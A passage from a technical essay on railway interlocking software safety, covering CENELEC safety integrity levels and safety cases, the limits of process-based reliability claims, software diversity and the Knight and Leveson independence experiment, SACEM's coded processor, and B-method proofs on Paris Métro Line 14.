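|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology, assertions | The program rejects an impossible report from the points, and each stored table carries a check code |
| Design and implementation | Modelling, modular approach, components, design and coding standards | A state diagram describes the life of a route |
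| Component analysis and testing | Static analysis, dynamic testing, measurement of test coverage | Reviewers and tools examine the code without running it, and testers then run it |

An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs, stopping with an error if the condition does not hold. Before clearing the north signal, for example, the program might assert that no conflicting route is in force. This catches many coding mistakes, but not the missing north/south pair, because the assertion looks up conflicts in the same incomplete table. Checks on application data are separate from these assertions.

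The state diagram lists every state a route can be in (idle, requested, points moving, locked, signal green, occupied) and every event that can happen to it. With six states and, for example, five events, there are 30 cases, and the engineer has to specify an action and a next state for each. A prose specification can easily omit what should happen if the track detector reports a vehicle while the points are moving, but in the diagram that omission is an empty cell that a simple tool can find.

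The strength of a coverage figure as evidence depends on what the supplier counts. Suppose the signal turns green only if there is no conflict, the track is clear and the points are locked. Two tests are enough to cover both branches of this decision, for example one with all three conditions true and one with a conflict. Neither tests the case where only the points are unlocked. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 the supplier should therefore measure more than branch coverage, for example coverage of the individual conditions within a decision.

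The approved combinations for component analysis both require dynamic testing and coverage, together with either formal proof or static analysis. A supplier that proves its program must therefore still test it by running it. Proof is graded HR (highly recommended), but a supplier that chooses the combination with static analysis does not have to justify leaving proof out. Two interlockings can thus both be rated SIL 4 although one has a machine-checked proof and the other has reviews and tests.

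### One list for two levels

In the architecture table, eight techniques go from recommended (R) at SIL 2 to highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3, and fully defined interfaces become mandatory. SIL 3 and SIL 4 have the same entries in every table of techniques, the same documents and the same rules on roles. SIL 1 and SIL 2 also share a set of techniques, so the five levels (including Basic Integrity) have three sets in total.

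The techniques therefore cannot account for the tenfold difference between the tolerable rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A charitable explanation for using the same list at both levels is that it contains everything the experts considered worth demanding, so SIL 3 software gets more care than it needs. In that case, the SIL 4 requirements are adequate only if the list is also good enough for the stricter rate.

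A supplier can also apply the same technique more or less thoroughly, for example by analysing all of the code or only part of it, and the assessor has to consider this. But EN 50716 has no scale for converting thoroughness into a level, so differences in thoroughness cannot account for a factor of exactly ten.

### The safety case and the assessor

The software documents feed into the safety case, which must have six parts under CENELEC's EN 50129: a system definition, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases and a conclusion. The draft of the new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), keeps the clauses on the safety case and on independent assessment.

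The technical safety report contains most of the argument. It has to show that the system works correctly when nothing is broken, and for software the main evidence is the validation report under the software standard. It also covers faults, including the sum of random failures from the junction's budget, and outside influences such as temperature and electrical interference. Finally, it lists the conditions that others must observe, such as a maintenance interval, and each condition has to refer to at least one hazard. If maintenance staff stop observing one of these conditions, the safety case's conclusion no longer holds, even though the equipment is unchanged.

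A supplier need not repeat all of this for each site. One safety case can cover the computer as a generic product, another the interlocking program and its signalling principles as a generic application, and a third the junction itself as a specific application. Other railways can accept the generic parts on the basis of the existing assessment, but the junction needs its own acceptance.

CENELEC then asks an independent safety assessor to judge whether the supplier has met the requirements of the standard and carried out the safety process adequately, and whether the system is fit for its purpose in terms of safety. The assessor chooses the methods, which can include interviews, audits, physical inspections and attendance at tests. The software assessor also evaluates the competence of the project staff. None of these tasks involves estimating how often the software will fail. The judgement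 of fitness for purpose comes closest, but it is a professional opinion.

The system may also undergo a trial in service, called safety qualification tests, before final approval. The railway and the supplier agree on the trial's length, taking into account how new and complex the system is. For example, six months at one site without a dangerous failure (an invented but plausible figure) would, by the formula from the previous section, support a rate of no more than about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95% confidence, which is some 70,000 times the SIL 4 limit. CENELEC describes the trial's purpose as increasing confidence, without claiming that it establishes a failure rate, and requires precautions during the trial because the system's safety is not yet fully assured.

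### From a good process to a low failure rate

The argument for the process is that each check removes some of the faults that earlier checks missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineers introduce 100 dangerous faults and each check finds nine in ten of those remaining. After four checks, an average of 0.01 dangerous faults remain, so about one program in a hundred contains one when it enters service.

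Whether this is good enough depends on how often a remaining fault causes a failure. Bishop (2005), in *SILS and Software*, calculated how many dangerous faults each SIL allows, assuming 10,000 hours of operation. A fault with failure rate r stays hidden for T hours with probability e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is r × e^(−rT). This is at most 1/(eT), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour after 10,000 hours. Dividing the limit for each SIL by this figure gives the second column below. The last column applies it to the example.

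| SIL | Dangerous faults per program, at most | Share of programs with a dangerous fault | Checks needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | one in 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.027 | one in 37 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | one in 370 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.00027 | one in 3,700 | 6 |

In this model every SIL costs one more independent check, whereas EN 50716 adds none between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

The model also depends on the checks being independent. If one of the 100 mistakes is a misunderstanding in the specification, and every check relies on that specification, none of them will catch it. The program then has one dangerous fault and fails to meet even SIL 1. The remark in the introduction to EN 50716 that there is "no known way to prove the absence of faults" applies above all to mistakes in specification and design. This is consistent with the entry on formal proof, because a proof checks the program against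 its specification and assumes the specification is correct.

The main objection is that nobody has measured how much the techniques achieve. In *Safety Integrity Levels*, a set of teaching notes, Johnson calls the reasoning circular: suppliers follow a recommended process because they cannot measure the failure rate, but then someone would have to measure how well the process works. Ladkin (2005) wrote that nobody had demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality. Ladkin's example was the Capability Maturity Model, which grades organisations by how well they control their work.

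The same doubt applies to individual entries in the list. EN 50716 highly recommends limiting the size and complexity of functions at every level. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020), a post to a system safety mailing list, gives the supposed link between a function's length and its faults as an example of a claim that has turned out to be flawed. It adds that the hypothesis may still be right, but that the available evidence does not prove it. A mailing-list post is weak evidence, but this one concerns a rule that suppliers follow on every project.

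Aviation has a comparable system of software levels but handles the lack of data differently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, under which safety engineers may not use failure rates derived from software levels in the way they use hardware failure rates. It also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software. Under EN 50716, the validator only has to consider whether to use analytical techniques, statistical techniques or both.

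Defenders of the process can answer that the lack of a measured correlation does not rule out an effect. Ladkin's criticism concerned models for organisations, while much of EN 50716 deals with what engineers do to the program itself. Ladkin accepts that rigorous mathematical and logical methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors. A language with strict type checking, for instance, prevents certain mistakes however well the company is managed. But Ladkin holds that these methods cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates.

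Critics also object that the process produces evidence about the engineers' activity and not about the product. Habli et al. discuss the weaknesses of relying on process quality and develop a safety argument that starts from the software product instead. The objection is only partly right for the railway standards. Review minutes show that people met, and a certificate shows that somebody attended a course, but a SIL 4 supplier must also produce evidence about the program itself, such as a coverage report, static analysis findings or a proof.

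Error seeding, one of the recommended techniques, gives a numerical estimate of the errors left in a program. Engineers insert known errors and see how many of them the tests find. If the tests find 45 of 50 seeded errors and also 18 real ones, the estimate is 20 real errors in total, so two remain. The estimate depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble real ones, and people find it hard to invent mistakes as obscure as the ones they make by accident. It also doesn't show how often the two remaining errors would cause a failure, or whether the failure would be dangerous. Error seeding can therefore show that a set of tests is poor, but it cannot support a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

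CENELEC claims less than the SIL table suggests. Under EN 50129, meeting the quality, safety management and technical conditions for a SIL does not mean that a supplier has achieved the corresponding failure rate. The methods are "considered to provide an appropriate level of confidence". This is reasonable, and it fits the approach in which the assessor starts from a belief that the program is fault-free. A disciplined process with independent checks is a good reason to think that a dangerous fault is unlikely. But it is hard to see how an assessor could use it to tell whether one program in 370 is faulty or one in 3,700. This becomes a problem when the supplier leaves systematic failures out of the calculation, because a level of confidence then takes the place of a rate.

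Because a systematic fault may remain despite the process measures, EN 50129 also requires the safety case to show which technical measures in the equipment reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

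## Diversity and error-detecting computers

Most technical measures against a remaining fault involve doing the same job more than once and comparing the results. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. CENELEC's software standard recommends redundancy (identical copies) mainly for detecting hardware faults, and diversity (versions that do the job in different ways) for software faults.

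### Several computers, one program

Britain's Solid State Interlocking, which British Rail introduced in 1985, runs identical software on three processors in a two-out-of-three arrangement. A command reaches the points or signals only if at least two processors agree. If one disagrees, the other two disconnect it and continue as a pair until a technician replaces it. The two computers in the junction's budget form a two-out-of-two arrangement, which sets the signals to red whenever they disagree. *Field Element Controller Platform for Safety Related Railways Applications* (Romera and Parro, 2003) describes a trackside controller that Alcatel offered in both arrangements for SIL 4.

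The third computer keeps trains running but does not make them safer. The pair in the budget had a rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. Three computers contain three pairs that could fail together, so under the same assumptions the rate rises to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Against a systematic mistake such as the missing north/south pair, a third computer helps no more than the second did.

### Two programs for one specification

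The copies have to differ to catch the mistake itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an early use of this approach by Swedish State Railways in the Gothenburg area. Two separately written programs controlled the points and signals, and the signals went to red if the programs' results differed.

At the junction, both programs would receive the request for the north route, the detector reports and the position of the points. Each would compute separately whether the signal may turn green, and the command would go out only if both allowed it. Suppose one programmer forgot to check that the points have locked. That program would allow green too early, but the other would not, so the signal would stay red. The mistake would delay a train and be recorded in the log.

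Two programs are enough here because the railway has a safe state. Where there is no safe state, as in an aircraft in flight, CENELEC suggests a majority vote, which needs at least three programs. The method is generally called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives another reason why interlocking suits the method. Two correct programs that calculate with decimals can produce slightly different results, so a comparison has to allow for small differences without letting real errors through. An interlocking works almost entirely with yes-or-no values, so its programs' results can be checked for an exact match. The programs can still make different but correct choices. If requests for the north and south routes arrive at the same moment, one program may favour the north and the other the south. The designers then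 have to add a point at which the programs agree on a choice, and every such point makes the two designs more alike.

Two programs do not protect against a mistake that both inherit. Both teams work from the same specification, and if both programs also read the same conflict table, neither will detect a conflicting pair that is missing from it.

### A main program and a safety monitor

Alcatel Austria began developing its Elektra interlocking in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes two channels that differ in design, with triplicated computers for availability. One channel performs all the interlocking functions. The other is a safety monitor that checks each command against its safety rules before the command takes effect.

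CENELEC calls such a monitor a safety bag and defines it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. It has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, but not that they are correct, so it lets a wrong route through if the route is set safely. At the junction, the main program has to know in which order to lock the points, when to release a route and what to show the signaller. The monitor needs only a few rules, for example that two signals whose routes share a set of points must never be green together.

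Because a monitor has a separate specification, it can catch mistakes that two programs with a common specification would share. Whether it does depends on where it gets its data. A monitor that looks up conflicts in the main program's table will miss the north/south pair, but one that works out conflicts from the track layout will catch it, because both routes use the same points. The monitor also resembles the simple backup in Littlewood's argument because its list of rules is short.

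### One program on a coded processor

French engineers took a different approach in the 1980s, when the RER line A, a suburban line through central Paris, had run out of capacity. To run trains closer together, the Paris transport operator RATP needed train protection that only a computer could provide. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) calls the resulting system, SACEM, the first safety-critical computing system on a railway, although the Gothenburg system came earlier. SACEM uses one computer and one program, but every number in the program carries a code that reveals errors during execution.

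Each number consists of a functional part, which is its ordinary value, and a coded part. Every variable has a fixed signature, a number that stays the same when the variable's value changes. With a small divisor of 97 for illustration, the coded part is the remainder after adding the signature to the value and dividing by 97. In this example, the onboard computer adds a safety margin to the braking distance.

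| | Value | Signature | Coded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 740 | 12 | 73 |
| Safety margin | 50 | 31 | 81 |
| Sum | 790 | 43 | 57 |

The computer adds the values and the coded parts separately. The coded parts add up to 154, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. To check the result, the computer subtracts the value from the coded part and again takes the remainder. This gives 43, the sum of the two signatures, unless there was an error.

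| What happens | Value | Coded part | Check gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 790 | 57 | 43 |
| A faulty circuit flips one bit of the value | 534 | 57 | 8 |
| The computer fetches another variable (value 20, signature 8) instead of the margin | 760 | 4 | 20 |
| The computer subtracts instead of adding | 690 | 89 | 78 |

The third and fourth rows show why the signatures are necessary. In both, the computer calculates correctly but with the wrong number or the wrong operation, so a plain remainder would still match the result. Two other errors need separate protection. If memory fails to update, the computer may use the braking distance from the previous cycle, so each coded part also includes a date that changes every cycle. The program also accumulates a further term as it runs, which comes out wrong if the program jumps to the wrong place.

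The expected result of 43 depends only on the signatures and the operations in the program, not on the braking distance, so a separate tool can calculate it from the source code in advance. The supplier stores this result as a reference outside the processor, in a controller built from fail-safe circuits. In every cycle the controller compares the processor's signature with the reference and checks the date. If either is wrong, it cuts the power to the safety outputs, and the train brakes.

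The same comparison catches compiler errors. If the compiler turns the addition into a subtraction, the running program produces 78, but the controller's reference value is 43. Chartier concludes that the compiler needs no special qualification. However, the supplier then has to trust the tool that calculates the reference.

With a divisor of 97, about one random error in 97 would happen to fit the code and go undetected. With 40 check bits, the chance is about one in 10¹². Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² undetected dangerous errors per hour for the processor, and 10⁻⁹ once the transmission between train and track is included. The chance per error matches the processor's hourly rate if the hardware makes one error an hour, which would be a very high error rate. The calculation also assumes that errors scatter evenly over all possible values, whereas real circuits tend to fail in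 patterns. Even a processor a thousand times worse than the theory would still be at 10⁻⁹, the strict end of SIL 4. Dollé slightly overstates the protection in *Vital Software* when he writes that Siemens's version detects any run-time error from the compiler or the hardware.

The coded processor does not detect mistakes in the source code. If the programmer typed a minus sign by mistake, the tool calculates 78 as the reference, the processor also produces 78, and the controller accepts the result. According to the French trade magazine Le Rail (2021), the coded processor guarantees that the computer executes the source code as written, while the B method, a technique of mathematical proof, protects the source code against mistakes in design and coding. Paris Métro Line 14 uses both.

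| Design | Hardware failure | Compiler error | Coding mistake | Wrong specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several computers, one program | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Two programs, one specification | Caught | Usually caught | Caught if the programs fail differently | Missed |
| Main program and monitor | Caught | Usually caught | Caught if it breaks one of the monitor's rules | Caught if the monitor's rules are right |
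| Coded processor | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The entries for two programs and for the monitor are conditional because separately written programs may fail at the same moment. If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the program has to decide) would fail together only once in 100 million.

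Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the early 1980s. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had used the specification, so its worst ambiguities had already been removed. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

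Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two of these cases, eight programs failed at once. Even programs written by students from different universities failed together. One such pair failed 2,297 and 936 times, and both programs failed on the same case 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

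About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking that the angle between them is zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds. Neither mistake came from the specification. Intelligent people overlook such things when a problem has an awkward special case.

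A theoretical argument by David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee, published in 1985, explains the result without assuming any contact between the teams. Some demands are simply harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given demand. The chance that one program fails on a random demand is the average of θ. For two programs it is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

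The independent result is correct only if the variance is zero, which means that all demands are equally hard. If they are not, the programs fail together more often, although nobody copied anything. For two programs that each fail on one demand in 10,000:

| Where the failures fall | Both fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all demands | 1 in 10⁸ |
| Only on the hardest 1% | 1 in 10⁶ |
| Only on the hardest 0.01% | 1 in 10⁴ |

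In the middle row, one demand in a hundred is hard, and each program fails on one hard demand in a hundred. Both programs therefore fail together on one hard demand in 10,000, or one demand in a million overall. In the last row, every program fails on every hard demand, so the second program adds no protection.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined the argument in 1989. If the two teams work by different methods, what is hard for one may be easy for the other, and their programs can then fail together less often than independent ones would. Bishop reports that in an experiment on a reactor protection program, some pairs of faults coincided far more often than chance would predict. Other pairs never coincided, because one program's fault always produced a wrong 0 and the other's always a wrong 1.

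Bishop also describes a cause of joint failures that has nothing to do with the programmers. Suppose two interlocking programs each misread a detector report once in a thousand cases, independently of each other. A misreading matters only when nothing else keeps the signal red, say in one case in ten. Each program then visibly fails once in 10,000 cases, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure once in 10⁸. But both errors matter only in the same one-in-ten cases, so the true rate is 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in 10⁷.

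### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming in 1977, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programs the product of a casual classroom process. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, against 0.27 in one of UCLA's own experiments, though they conceded that UCLA's test cases may have been deliberately difficult. They added that a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had failures in common with one by a student who had none. The critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs beforehand, and that nobody had shown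 that more testing removes shared faults in particular.

The critics contrasted their own 64-page specification with Knight and Leveson's six-page one. Knight and Leveson considered both tasks small, and thought the longer specification was a disadvantage because it prescribed the algorithms and so left the teams less room to differ. The critics also reported that only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance was identical. But independence concerns failures, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. UCLA had not tested for such shared failures. NASA did, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the NASA team.

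Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger case on the question they asked, but two other objections matter more for railways. One came from Mark Joseph, another critic, who argued that a joint failure is harmful only if the programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson rejected this because a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is true for an aircraft. For an interlocking, however, no answer means a red signal, so the experiment's count of joint failures overstates the danger. The overstatement is limited, because a signal can only be green or not green, so two programs that are both wrong about the same signal must give the same wrong answer.

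Bishop's objection is that the missile program may be close to a worst case, because it contains many conditions of the form "this or that or that", which hide errors as in the detector example. The NASA programs offered little scope for this effect, yet a majority vote among three of them failed on average only about four times less often than a single program.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that an experiment can reveal that mediocre programs do not fail independently, but cannot confirm that very good ones, such as a pair of SIL 4 programs, do. Suppose each program in such a pair fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred-year test would probably produce no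 joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs are independent. The paper also shows how much depends on the assumption of independence. With three programs that each fail once in a million runs, and one run per second, the probability of a system failure within an hour is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, it can be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

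According to the annex to CENELEC's EN 50716, diverse versions of a program "too often fail on the same inputs", even if they use different algorithms. The annex adds that there is currently no effective method to assess the level of either design or functional diversity. A supplier can therefore cite a second program in the safety case, but cannot say by what factor it reduces the risk.

### What a second program still buys

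A second program usually reduces failures, though by an unknown factor. In the middle row of the table above, it reduces them a hundredfold, which is a large improvement but less than the ten-thousandfold reduction expected if the two programs failed independently.

Using two programs also lowers the standard each must meet. By Bishop's later calculation in the previous section, only about one SIL 4 program in 3,700 may contain a dangerous fault. A pair that goes to red on any disagreement is unsafe only if both programs are faulty. If faults arose independently, one program in 61 could be faulty, because 61 × 61 is about 3,700. An assessor can much more easily believe that a good team meets that figure. But if one specification in a thousand contains an error that both teams follow, at least one pair in a thousand will be unsafe. Bishop's survey suggests that such errors are a serious problem.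 In a German experiment on reactor software, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 initial faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

Diversity also reduces the work of testing. Engineers can run two programs on the same millions of inputs and examine only the cases in which the outputs differ. When researchers repeated the testing of the reactor protection programs in this way, they found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, the method found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, about as many as more laborious methods did. It doesn't find faults that cause the same wrong output in every program.

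Bishop considers diversity a viable option for railway interlocking, where the requirements are well established and there is often no other way to do the job. When requirements are less settled, a second program may only implement the same wrong specification, and a separate protective system of a different kind is the better choice. Bishop also notes that, paradoxically, diversity gives the most confidence when the programs are already unlikely to contain faults, so it cannot replace a careful development process.

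The usual objection to diversity is that a second program costs about as much as the first. That may be changing. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. There is at least as much reason to doubt that versions from the same model make different mistakes as there was with versions written by students. Knight and Leveson also complained that only one of the university experiments they knew of had compared diversity with other uses of the same money, such as more sophisticated testing or formal verification, and that complaint still applies.

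## Formal proof with the B method on Paris Métro Line 14

The coded processor in SACEM, on RER line A, could not detect mistakes in the source code, and the system had no second program to compare results with. Safety therefore depended on correct source code. The operator, RATP, did not think that tests alone could establish this, so the engineers had to prove that the code was correct.

### Proving SACEM after the event

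*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which drew on interviews with the people involved, reports that Pierre Chapront of the lead contractor, GEC Alsthom, believed that such novel software would need exhaustive testing and that this was impossible. Around 1980 he found an alternative in the work of the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure in a program, the engineer writes down one condition that must hold at the start and another that must hold at the end, then proves from the code that whenever the first holds, the second will too. For a procedure that calculates a braking distance, the first condition might be that the speed is within the train's range, and the second that the result is no shorter than the distance the train needs. The engineers proved 111 procedures in the onboard program and 21 in the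 trackside program.

*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that unsafe behaviour appeared in trials on the line after the validation phase had ended, and that proof then led software experts to bugs that the test campaigns had missed. The slides for the same talk give about 20 unsafe scenarios, while *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) counts 10 unsafe bugs. One bug can cause several scenarios, so the two figures may describe the same findings.

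With Hoare's method, the engineers had written the conditions procedure by procedure with the code in front of them, so nobody could be sure that the conditions together ensured the train's safety. RATP therefore asked for a new specification. One group wrote it from the requirements downwards while another worked upwards from the procedures until the two met, which exposed 15 to 20 differences. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, say that the conditions derived this way were more adequate and more complete than the original ones.

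Craigen and colleagues report that the work took 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours per line. Proof and respecification took up 54% of the validation effort and did not reduce GEC Alsthom's testing effort.

The group that worked downwards used the B method, then still new, and GEC Alsthom later used B from the start on smaller projects. Dehbonei and Mejia list train protection for the Calcutta metro with about 3,000 lines of code, speed control for French main lines with 19,000, and an interlocking with 3,000. Craigen and colleagues found that the engineers on the main-line system left out part of the proof to meet the deadline. RATP had more ambitious plans for its next line, Line 14. In 1993 it paid for Atelier B, an industrial set of tools for the method, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the line's train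 protection.

### A small interlocking in B

Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025), who devised the B method, had been one of the software experts on SACEM. In B, engineers describe the program in logic and set theory. They then rewrite the description in steps until it is close to code, and prove at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one.

The interlocking at the junction is small enough to show how this works. Suppose it has a third route, which leaves the south line for a yard just before the points. The yard route conflicts with the south route, because both use the southern approach, but not with the north route. In slightly simplified notation, a B model of the junction looks like this:

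| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Table | conflict = {(north, south), (south, north), (south, yard), (yard, south)} |
| Variable | locked, the set of locked routes |
| Invariant | (a, b) ∉ conflict for all routes a and b in locked |
| Start | locked = ∅ |
| lock(r) | If (r, s) ∉ conflict for every s in locked, add r to locked; otherwise change nothing |
| release(r) | Remove r from locked |

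The invariant is a condition that must hold in every state of the program. Here it is the safety requirement that no two locked routes conflict.

In *Formal Methods*, Abrial uses induction to prove the invariant. If it holds at the start and every command preserves it, it always holds. The junction therefore needs only three proofs, one for the starting state and one each for the lock and release operations. Checking every sequence of commands would be impractical. There are six commands, to lock or release each of three routes, and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences of twenty commands. A computer that tried a million sequences per second would need more than a century.

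For the starting state, the proof is immediate, because an empty set contains no conflicting pair. Releasing a route is just as easy, since removing a route from a set without conflicts cannot create one. Locking takes more work. From the text of the operation, a tool derives the proof obligation, which is the statement that the engineers have to prove:

- **Given:** (a, b) ∉ conflict for all a and b in locked. This is the invariant before the command.
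- **Given:** (r, s) ∉ conflict for every s in locked. This is the check in the operation.
- **Given:** the conflict table is symmetrical, and no route conflicts with itself.
- **To prove:** (a, b) ∉ conflict for all a and b in locked ∪ {r}.

Each of routes a and b is either an old member of the set or the new route r, so there are four cases.

| a | b | Why a and b do not conflict |
|---|---|---|
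| in locked | in locked | The invariant held before the command |
| r | in locked | The check |
| in locked | r | The check, because the table is symmetrical |
| r | r | No route conflicts with itself |

The proof covers any number of routes and any table with the two stated properties, so a supplier can prove the generic program once and reuse it, provided someone checks that each site's table has those properties.

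If the programmer leaves out the check, the proof fails in the case where a is the new route and b an old one. The prover has to prove (r, b) ∉ conflict but has no hypothesis that implies it. The statement is false when the north route is locked and r is the south route, which is the combination that causes the collision at the junction.

A tester would find that mistake within minutes, but other mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose the check is in place, but the table lists each conflict only once, as (north, south) without (south, north). If a signaller requests north while south is locked, the program looks up (north, south), finds the conflict and refuses. If the signaller requests south while north is locked, the program looks up (south, north), finds nothing and clears both signals. A tester who always locks the south route first will miss the mistake. The B proof fails, because the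 case where a is an old route and b the new one can be proved only if the table is symmetrical.

A proof can fail even when the program is correct, because the prover may be too weak to prove a true statement. Dehbonei and Mejia treat every obligation the tool cannot prove as a sign of a potential error. Engineers then investigate it with an interactive prover, choosing the steps while the computer checks them.

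The invariant is also not enough by itself, because an interlocking that refused every request would satisfy it. The model therefore has to specify what the operation does when a request is acceptable, and the finished code has to behave that way.

Invariants in real train protection have the same form. In Dehbonei and Mejia's example, the emergency brake variable must be TRUE whenever the current speed exceeds the allowed speed.

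### From a set to an array

Ada, the language usual in these projects, has no ready-made sets of this kind, so the engineers have to replace the set of locked routes with something that a computer can store. In B this step is called refinement. One option is an array with one entry per route, here called flag, whose entries are TRUE or FALSE. If the north and yard routes are locked, then flag(north) and flag(yard) are TRUE and flag(south) is FALSE. The engineer also has to write down how the array relates to the set:

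locked = {s | flag(s) = TRUE}

The slides *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) show that Siemens, which took over Matra's business, used a formula of the same form for the occupied sections of track on a later project.

The operation that locks a route now becomes a loop:

```
ok := TRUE
for each route s:
    if (r, s) ∈ conflict and flag(s) = TRUE then ok := FALSE
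if ok = TRUE then flag(r) := TRUE
```

To show that this agrees with the set version, the engineer proves an invariant for the loop: after each pass, ok is TRUE exactly when none of the routes examined so far is both locked and in conflict with r. The invariant holds before the first pass because the program has not examined any routes. Each pass preserves it, and after the last pass it covers every route, so it is then the same condition as the check in the set version. The engineer must also show that the loop ends, which it does because each pass leaves one fewer route to examine.

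If the loop stops one route too early, its invariant at the end covers every route except the last, but the set version checks them all, so the proof fails at that route. A test would reveal the mistake only if the tester had locked the last route in the table and then requested one that conflicts with it.

The other obligation concerns the update. If the array matched the set before the command, it must also match afterwards:

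locked ∪ {r} = {s | flag′(s) = TRUE}

Here flag′ is the array after the entry for r has changed to TRUE. Route r belongs to both sides, and nothing has changed for any other route, so the two sides are equal. Every step of the array version therefore corresponds to a step of the set version, so the engineers do not have to prove again that locked routes never conflict.

A real program goes through several such steps. The last version is written in a restricted subset of the B language that a translator can turn directly into Ada or C. This subset excludes pointers, dynamic memory allocation and floating-point numbers. Interlockings can easily do without these, but programs that use floating-point arithmetic need a different method.

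### The software of Line 14

Line 14, known during the project as Météor, opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The project used the B method for the safety-critical software, about a third of the program, which controls train movement, stopping and the opening of train and platform doors. This software runs on three types of computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track and one on each train. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain that the designers also provided for trains with drivers on the same track. The computers therefore had to locate every train by combining reports from track detectors and light barriers with position messages from the equipped trains.

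All of this safety software runs in fixed cycles of 350 milliseconds, and nothing interrupts a cycle. This suits B well, because the proofs deal with one sequence of steps at a time. Dehbonei and Mejia had used the method on systems with the same structure, but could not confirm that it would suit programs that run several tasks in parallel.

*Météor: a successful application of B in a large project* (Behm, Benoît and colleagues at Matra, 1999) is the main account of the project. Matra's engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. Atelier B proved 81% of the obligations automatically, and 92% after Matra customised it. Engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively. When Ladkin asked on a system safety mailing list how many obligations such projects had left open, Mentre (2014) replied in *Scalability of Formal Methods*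 that there were none.

Abrial estimates that the interactive proofs took 7.1 person-months. He calculated this from a rate of 15 proofs per person per day and 21 working days per month, not from recorded hours. The figure excludes the time spent writing the models.

Customising the prover included giving it additional rules, and a single wrong rule can undermine every proof that relies on it. Suppose an engineer adds the false rule "if x belongs to A ∪ B, then x belongs to A", which looks harmless in a long list. The prover could then conclude that every route in locked ∪ {r} was already in locked. The invariant would follow at once, and the version of the junction program without any check would pass.

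*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) describes how RATP checked the prover. Outside experts examined it, and RATP had a second prover built using a different technique. The second prover confirmed most of the first one's rules, and a committee proved the rest by hand. The second prover was then checked with another small prover. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B, but the paper does not present the method as cheap or easy.

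The translation into Ada could also introduce mistakes, because the proofs apply to the last B version and not to the Ada text. Matra used two independently developed translators, so the supplier can compile one Ada text and calculate the reference signature for the coded processor from the other. If one of the translators makes a mistake, the signatures don't match and the train brakes.

### Which tests the proof replaced

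Matra dropped the tests of individual components (unit tests) and of their connections (integration tests), and kept the functional tests of the complete software.

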